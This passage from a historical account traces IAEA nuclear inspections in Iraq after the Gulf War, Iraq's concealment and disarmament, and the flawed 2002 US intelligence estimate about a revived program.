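A delegation that included Blix went to Baghdad at the end of June and got no immediate result. But the photographs were hard to explain away, and pressure was growing to tighten sanctions. On July 7 Iraq admitted that it had worked on enriching uranium by EMIS, centrifuges and chemical methods, though it still called the program peaceful. According to Thorne, Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

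The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on July 18. In Resolution 707, on August 15, the Security Council demanded immediate and unconditional access to all sites and a "full, final and complete" account of Iraq's weapons programs. The resolution also banned all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The ban meant that Iraq could no longer explain away a suspicious laboratory as civilian nuclear research.

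### The papers in Baghdad

In two buildings in central Baghdad, inspectors found proof that Iraq had wanted a bomb. Acting on intelligence from member states, the sixth inspection team entered the buildings unannounced in late September. In one, they found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers by force and returned them after about six hours. They later admitted that they had used the time to remove everything from Group 4, which worked on the weapon itself.

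They missed some of it, because several inspectors were carrying hidden documents. One was a progress report on Al Atheer for the first half of 1990, which showed that the plant's real purpose was to develop and produce nuclear weapons. The inspectors also learned the code name PC-3 from it. According to Dillon and Baute, the trunks held about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that PC-3 produced.

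The next day the team searched PC-3's headquarters and found many more papers, which helped explain how Iraq had secretly bought equipment abroad. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors take the papers. The team spent four days in the car park, with television crews broadcasting the standoff, before leaving with documents.

Thorne reports that in October Iraq admitted Al Atheer had been meant partly for weapons work, while Baute says Iraq denied this until 1995. The admission may have been narrow. Dillon and Baute describe Iraqi officials insisting that the plant only studied what Iraq would need if its leaders ever decided to build a weapon.

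On October 11, 1991, the Security Council adopted Resolution 715, which approved the long-term monitoring plans. In Dillon and Baute's view, the IAEA's plan gave it rights of access far beyond anything a state would grant voluntarily. Iraq rejected the resolution and did not accept it until November 1993.

### What the inspectors destroyed

Demolition began in October 1991, and the IAEA had finished most of it by November 1992. Workers crushed centrifuge rotors in a press, filled glove boxes with cement, and cut up the EMIS magnets with a plasma tool that the Iraqis had developed. Thorne noticed that Iraqi officials deceived the inspectors on an enormous scale, but cooperated completely once their leaders had decided to give up a particular lie.

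The figures below come mostly from the IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report* of October 1997.

| Target | Amount | Method and date |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, mainly at Al Atheer, Tarmiya and Al Sharqat | Over 50,000 square meters of floor space | Explosives, mostly April to September 1992 |
| Equipment | 1,900 to 2,500 items | Crushing, cutting or filling with cement or resin, mostly 1991 and 1992 |
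| Aluminum alloys for centrifuges | Over 500 tonnes | Melting with poorer metal, January 1992 |
| Maraging steel, a very strong steel for centrifuges | About 76 tonnes | Melting with an equal amount of high-carbon steel, November 1992 |
| Reactor fuel | About 145 kg of uranium, of which 49 kg was highly enriched | Shipment to Russia, November 1991 to February 1994 |

The IAEA's figure for equipment is lower than Dillon and Baute's. The agency's own inventory adds up to about 2,500 items, so the higher figure looks right. The lower figure may leave out the EMIS parts and some air filters, since the total without them is almost exactly 1,900.

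The inspectors also cut the power supply at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat by about 90 percent, an easy and effective precaution against a return to EMIS.

Removing the fuel was probably the most important step, because the fuel was the only material in Iraq that could have gone into a bomb quickly. The fresh Soviet fuel left Iraq in November 1991, after a long search for a contractor willing to take it. The irradiated fuel followed in two shipments, in December 1993 and on February 12, 1994. The second included 38 assemblies of French fuel, which had survived both bombings. Iraq kept its natural uranium and about 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a store near Tuwaitha under IAEA control.

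Bombing had already done much of the demolition, but Iraqis moved or buried magnets, centrifuge parts, fuel and papers. Recovering these required inspectors on the ground.

### Kamel's defection and the documents of 1995

By 1995 the IAEA still did not know how far Iraq had got with weapon design and had contradictory evidence about where the centrifuge work took place. On August 7 that year, Hussein Kamel, who had run the whole effort, fled to Jordan. Five days later Iraq invited the inspectors to Baghdad, where officials admitted the crash program of 1990, the purpose of Al Atheer and the role of Rashdiya.

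The officials said that Kamel had hidden all this from the government. Dillon and Baute thought this unlikely, but the IAEA did not challenge the claim because it wanted the information to keep coming. At the end of the visit, the Iraqis claimed to have discovered a cache of documents at Kamel's chicken farm, which the IAEA puts at more than 500,000 pages.

IAEA officials met Kamel in Amman on August 22 but learned almost nothing about the nuclear program that Iraq had not just told them. Iraq had made those disclosures because it expected him to talk after he left. In October, Iraq also handed over an optical disc with about 270 reports by Group 4, which showed more progress on the bomb's explosives than Iraq had admitted. The IAEA rejected Iraq's 74-page declaration and kept asking questions until the revised version, with its appendices, exceeded 2,000 pages.

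All this added mostly to the inspectors' knowledge and led them to destroy little more, because they had dismantled nearly all of the program before they fully understood it. Between September 1995 and July 1997 the IAEA removed 17 tonnes of maraging steel, more than 200 magnetic parts for centrifuges and at most a few dozen other items.

### How the inspectors found things

Inspectors used aerial photographs, some taken by U-2 spy planes, to decide where to look. The photographs showed much less of what went on inside buildings, and Baute considers them far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work existed. To help establish this, inspectors took swipe samples by wiping surfaces with cloth, which laboratories searched for particles of uranium or plutonium that can remain after the equipment is gone. Baute lists the technique among those that exposed most of the program well before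 1995.

Surprise visits gave Iraq less time to clear a site, as the convoy showed. The documents established what a building was for, which photographs and samples could not. Iraq could call Al Atheer a materials center as long as inspectors had only its furnaces and presses as evidence.

Intelligence from member states led inspectors to the convoy and the Baghdad offices. In 1994 it also helped them get Iraq to admit to a failed laser enrichment project. But when inspectors searched for a reported underground reactor in February 1992, they found nothing. According to Baute, states shared more information after 1995, once they saw that the IAEA could handle secrets.

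The whole investigation took little labor, considering that the program had employed several thousand people. The IAEA counts 29 campaigns, more than 500 site inspections and more than 5,000 person-days. Dillon and Baute count 30 campaigns, while *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, gives 34 teams, 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days. The totals probably differ because of how visits were grouped, since the thirtieth campaign consisted of five visits, and adding those to the other 29 makes 34. Iraq's count of person-days, which excludes the monitoring inspections, comes to about 14 years of one person's time.

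Monitoring became permanent in August 1994, when the IAEA stationed a group in Baghdad. By August 1998 the agency had carried out almost 1,500 monitoring inspections, most of them unannounced, according to its report *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). About 85 were joint visits with UNSCOM to sites that had useful equipment but no evidence of wrongdoing. Inspectors also tested Iraq's rivers and lakes every six months, with methods sensitive enough to pick up isotopes from hospitals. They found no sign of banned nuclear work.

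### What "no indications" meant

In October 1997 the IAEA reported "no indications" that Iraq retained any physical capability to make weapons material in useful amounts. It also had no indications that Iraq had built a weapon, acquired weapons material abroad or produced more than a few grams of its own.

In a 1998 report excerpted in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA warned that finding "no indication" of banned items was not a statement of their "non-existence". To prove that Iraq had no centrifuges, for example, inspectors would have had to search the whole country at once.

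The IAEA said it might miss centrifuge parts, copies of weapon documents, design work on computers and a small centrifuge cascade. It also could not rule out an undetected duplicate of a known plant, though it thought this unlikely. Detection would be much harder if Iraq bought weapons material abroad, because there would be no enrichment plant to find. The agency left the Security Council to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

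Some of that uncertainty mattered less than it seems, because the reactor fuel was gone. Without that fuel as feed, a small hidden cascade would have taken decades to make enough material for a bomb.

In November 1997, the Action Team's leader briefed the Council on five questions that remained open, according to notes circulated with Annan (1997), *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*. One concerned a government committee that Iraq said it had set up in June 1991 to limit the damage from its treaty violations. When the inspectors asked who sat on it, Iraq said that it had never existed. The inspectors worried that such a committee might still be directing the concealment. Iraq also said that it had destroyed its file on foreign offers of help, and it would not explain why Kamel had kept his cache. By April 1998, Iraq had largely answered the other two questions, which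 were about the program's technical achievements and Iraq's postwar purchasing.

Critics thought the IAEA was too relaxed. The Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group quoted in the FAS compilation, argued in May 1998 that Iraq might build a bomb before anyone noticed, since it lacked only the fissile material. But fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. The warning was fair about purchases abroad, a risk the IAEA had raised itself, but the institute did not identify any remaining way for Iraq to make the material at home. A later account from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding as of December 1998.

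### The end of inspections and the Additional Protocol

In the autumn of 1997 Iraq expelled American inspectors, and monitoring stopped for about three weeks. On August 5, 1998, Iraq suspended cooperation more broadly. Inspectors could still take environmental samples and visit the sites that Iraq routinely declared, but they could not inspect other sites or investigate the old program. These restricted inspections were much like the system that had failed in the 1980s. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq on December 16, and did not return until November 2002.

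Dillon and Baute describe two views of the bombing. On the first, it ended the inspections, which were the only practical assurance that Iraq was not rebuilding. On the second, it kept the oil embargo in place and so denied Iraq money that it might have spent on a new program even with inspectors present. Both can be true, but without inspectors nobody could check whether the embargo was enough.

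The IAEA learned from Iraq that inspecting only declared sites was not enough. Before 1991, its inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the center. Dillon and Baute accept that safeguards failed in Iraq but blame the rules rather than the people applying them. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

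Baute argues that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That seems plausible because they already visited the site. It seems less plausible for Rashdiya, whose role Iraq concealed until 1995 from inspectors with much stronger rights than the protocol gives. States also have to agree to the protocol, and in 2001 Dillon and Baute complained that few had brought it into force.

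## Why a disarmed Iraq was not believed, 1991 to 2003

When the inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq had gone about seven years without a nuclear weapons program. Four years later, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that it was rebuilding one, and in March 2003 the United States invaded. Both governments contributed to the mistake. Iraq's part began with an order Saddam gave in 1991.

### Secret destruction

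Saddam at first wanted to continue the nuclear program after the Gulf War. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge team at Rashdiya, recalled an immediate order to resume work. Saddam changed course after the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms and carried a threat of renewed war. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on recordings and papers that US forces captured in 2003, describes a broad order to destroy the banned weapons and cover up the work behind them.

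Kamel persuaded Saddam to declare only what the inspectors already knew. He told Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. The leadership expected the inspections to be short and the sanctions to end soon afterward.

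In the nuclear program, Iraqis hid more than they destroyed. The Iraq Survey Group found that in late May 1991 Kamel had equipment and documents moved around the country and ordered a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the nuclear papers. At Rashdiya, Obeidi had to strip the centrifuge laboratory to its frame, remove the topsoil and build a replica with no detectable uranium. Much of the hidden equipment eventually reached the IAEA, whose inspectors destroyed it and documented the destruction. This is probably why the nuclear questions were closer to being settled in 1998 than those about chemical and biological weapons.

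Iraq's disarmament was hard to prove because it had destroyed weapons in secret and had also destroyed many of the records. Inspectors could not easily tell weapons destroyed without witnesses from weapons still in hiding. Iraq did have papers on how it had used up and destroyed its missile propellant, which would have helped its case, but it hid them because they would also have revealed that it had made its own oxidizer before 1991.

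### Three explanations for Iraq's behavior

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were trapped by their own earlier lies. Further revelations made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also struggled to get officials to carry out his decisions, because they feared that a disclosure would anger him even if he had authorized it.

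Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Baghdad. In his view, Iraq had little reason to confess because Washington never gave it good reason to believe that confessing would end the punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping the sanctions would end at once, but they remained in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait to try to force an end to the sanctions, then backed down.

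The disclosures that followed Kamel's defection in 1995 fit this argument, since Iraq no longer expected to keep its secrets. A CIA review in 2004 called them a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. At the time, they convinced Western analysts that Iraq was skilled at deception and was probably hiding more.

The United States was also becoming less willing to lift sanctions in return for disarmament. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain refused. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and called for a new government in Baghdad. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's overthrow official US policy. By then Saddam was telling his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not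 it let inspectors in. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, later said that lifting sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders.

Ordinary Iraqis suffered the most. Before the war Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. Pauly puts its gross domestic product at $180 billion in 1990 and $20 billion in 1998. His figure for 1991, less than half a billion dollars, cannot be right, since it would mean under $30 per person for the year. UNICEF estimated in 1999 that half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued, but surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and the original data now look unreliable. The hardship was still real, and Saddam made it worse in 1995 when he at first refused the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days to buy food and medicine.

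An older explanation is that Saddam was bluffing so that Iran, Israel and possible rebels at home would think he still had banned weapons. Pauly found no new evidence for this in the captured records. The explanation fits the nuclear program especially badly, because Iraq had never had a bomb and its officials spent years insisting the program was over. But a 1998 recording leaves some room for it. Saddam told senior colleagues "We have nothing; not even one screw", because he feared they might think otherwise. If they could be unsure, Iran could be too, whether or not Saddam intended it.

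Pauly's account is most convincing from about 1996, when American officials were openly saying that compliance would not be enough. It works less well for April 1991, when Iraq filed its first false declaration before it had seen how the Council would respond. Braut-Hegghammer's better explains why the early lies were so hard to undo.

### The estimate of October 2002

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war, they were shocked to learn that they had underestimated the size of its program, and they spent the 1990s expecting Saddam to start again. According to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, the agencies judged in 1997 that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they did not know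 whether it had already started.

Until 1998 the agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors for information. After that they had satellite pictures, fragmentary reports of Iraqi purchases and accounts from people who had left the country. As late as December 2000 they still saw no major steps toward a new program. Their judgment began to change in 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes.

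In September 2002, with Congress about to debate war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the agencies. Analysts had one day of meetings to argue over the draft, and no outside experts reviewed it. In the resulting estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it bought the fissile material abroad. They had only moderate confidence in the 2007 to 2009 estimate.

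The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that he was running a coherent program, and it refused to predict when he would get them. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. But it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program, citing purchases of magnets and machinery, Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists and reports about African uranium.

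That other evidence was thin. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the magnets were probably for missiles and that nothing showed nuclear scientists had recently regrouped. The estimate also reported that Saddam had told Iraq's atomic energy commission that its responsibilities had doubled, but he had said something similar in a televised speech praising people who worked on medicines.

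The public version of the document expressed more certainty than the classified one. It left out the departments' dissents and used phrases such as "most analysts assess", as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out. The classified text said "we judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts, but *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version, stated as fact that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them.

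### Centrifuge parts or rocket casings

The CIA first wrote about the tubes on April 10, 2001, saying without explanation that they had little use except in uranium enrichment. A centrifuge rotor must be very strong to survive high speeds, and the tubes' aluminum alloy, 7075-T6, is strong enough. Nuclear export rules controlled such tubes. In July, after another country had seized a shipment of about 2,000, a US intelligence assessment said that their dimensions matched a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had described in the 1950s.

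Iraq's tubes did not match Zippe's centrifuge designs. They were 900 millimeters long with walls 3.3 millimeters thick, while his closest design was 332 millimeters long with walls 1 millimeter thick. Only the inner diameter, about 74 millimeters, was nearly the same. The tubes looked more like an older American design by Jesse Beams, but Iraq had tried a version of that design in the 1980s and given up. The Energy Department knew of nobody who had ever linked such machines into a working cascade. When its analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be following, a CIA analyst suggested that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that the agency could not speculate.

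On May 9, 2001, a month after the CIA's first paper, the Energy Department reported that Iraq had bought similar tubes before, for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. The rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 matched the new ones in alloy, length, diameter and thickness. The rest of the argument was over details. The table draws on the Senate committee's report and, for the price, on Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*.

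| Evidence | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Tighter than rockets usually need | Two to five times looser than a rotor needs |
| Quantity, 60,000 or more | Iraq bought extra to allow for rejects | Far more than the 10,000 to 20,000 a centrifuge plant would need |
| Anodized (protective) coating | Iraqis may have thought rotors needed it | Prevents the corrosion that had ruined tubes stored outdoors |
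| Pressure tests | Stress the metal about as much as spinning does | Normal for rocket casings but not for rotors |
| Price | Too high for an ordinary rocket | An American manufacturer quoted an even higher price |
| Secret purchasing | Typical of the old nuclear program | Iraq had to hide all its arms imports |

The tubes would also have made very poor centrifuges. An Energy Department analyst told Senate staff that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes." The department estimated that Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 such centrifuges to produce 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) a year. At the usual 200 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, that is 5,000 SWU a year, or 0.3 to 0.4 per machine, compared with 1.9 for Iraq's 1990 prototype.

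The CIA held to its view partly because the Army's conventional weapons specialists said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But their analyst did not know that Iraq had 160,000 such tubes for its rockets in 1989. The CIA also hired contractors, who saw only the material it gave them and reported after one day. Many CIA papers on the tubes went only to senior officials, so analysts elsewhere could not challenge them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he learned of the dispute only in mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

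The tubes' precision was the CIA's best argument that they were meant for centrifuges, but the Iraq Survey Group later found an ordinary explanation. In 2000 an Iraqi committee tightened the specifications because the rockets were inaccurate. An engineer then asked for one measurement to be twice as exact as necessary, so that the tubes would be sure to pass inspection. The minister in charge had been furious about corroded tubes, and his staff were afraid of sending him more bad ones. Some oddities remained, such as Iraq's acceptance of cruder homemade tubes, but the investigators found no sign of a centrifuge design that used tubes of this size.

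### The Niger papers

The estimate also said Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium in Africa. It cited a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake. The State Department's bureau called such claims "highly dubious", and the agencies left them out of the estimate's key judgments. President George W. Bush nonetheless cited British intelligence about African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

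The IAEA concluded that the documents behind the Niger story were forged, and outside experts agreed. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, from April 2003, adds that this did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. Lord Butler's 2004 British inquiry called Britain's claim well founded because it rested on other intelligence, about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. Jafar told the Iraq Survey Group that the official, an ambassador, had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad.

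The survey group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found a letter from May 2001 in which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium. Iraq already had about 500 tons of uranium compounds stored at Tuwaitha. A secret purchase would have been useful mainly for feeding a hidden enrichment plant, and Iraq had not rebuilt even the plants that prepare uranium for enrichment.

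### The inspectors return

In November 2002, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1441 that Iraq readmit inspectors, and Saddam agreed. US threats of invasion were probably decisive. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain this concession, since by then Saddam had every reason to expect punishment whether or not he complied.

Between November 27, 2002, and March 17, 2003, IAEA teams averaging 14 people made 237 inspections at about 148 places, 27 of them new. They went into more than 1,600 buildings, usually without warning. They also drove about 8,000 kilometers with radiation detectors and copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and procurement offices. Iraq promptly let them into every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds.

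The inspectors found that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked at the company that had succeeded Rashdiya. None of the magnets Iraq had declared were directly usable in a centrifuge. At the rocket factory, the inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes, many more tubes ruined by corrosion, and managers who expected to run out of good tubes within 12 to 18 months. These findings should have settled the argument, but the CIA decided that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors.

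The inspections had gaps. Only two Iraqi scientists agreed to speak in private without a tape recorder. Iraq had moved 32 tonnes of HMX, an explosive that could be used in a nuclear weapon, and said most of it had gone to civilian uses. Inspectors visited the places where Iraq said it had used the explosive, but they had no technical way to confirm the amounts used.

When the IAEA withdrew on March 17, it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived program but had not finished its review. It expected to need another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance, and even then some uncertainty would remain. Waiting would have added very little nuclear risk. Even the United States estimated that Iraq was at least four years from a bomb unless it bought the material abroad, and continued inspections would have made any material it bought harder to use.

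By then Iraq could probably have done little to prevent an invasion. Bush had said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. In February 2003 Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, urged Iraqi officials over dinner in Baghdad to be more open. One of the officials replied, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen." The final US ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave the country, and Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if he left.

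### What the search found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had not resumed work on centrifuges, EMIS or weapon design, and its ability to do so had steadily declined. The investigators interviewed the people most likely to have known about a revival, including Jafar and Obeidi.

Saddam's intentions were less clear. Several senior Iraqis assumed that he would restart the program once sanctions ended, and he had said he would develop whatever weapons he needed to counter Iran. The regime stopped former nuclear scientists from leaving the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s. Two former enrichment officials had kept banned documents and equipment in case the work resumed.

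All this suggests that Saddam wanted to keep the option open. But the testimony about his plans was mostly assumption, and he put ending the sanctions first. Some of the activity also had ordinary explanations, since a poor country with few engineers would want to keep the ones it had anyway. Restarting would have been slow, because Iraq would have had to redevelop centrifuge manufacturing, build thousands of centrifuges and make tonnes of the uranium gas they use.

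### Bad analysis or political pressure

In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the intelligence had not supported the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It blamed "group think", saying that analysts expected to find a hidden program, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and explained away contrary evidence. The WMD Commission agreed, though it thought the suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record. It said that analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, for example, the CIA called this a probable cover story.

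Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. That finding relied partly on the analysts' own accounts, and people do not always notice or admit such pressure. But the dates support the finding on the tubes, because the CIA adopted its view of them in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and well before the public campaign for war.

Those findings do not clear the political leaders, because the Senate committee had not yet examined how they used the intelligence. When it finished that work in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion but thought the government's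 public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry found that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options.

The analysts made the original error, and political leaders then expressed more certainty than the analysts had. A better estimate might not have stopped the war, since Bush had apparently decided to remove Saddam months before the senators asked for an estimate. But it would have made the nuclear argument much harder to make to Congress, which voted to authorize the war about ten days after the agencies approved the estimate.
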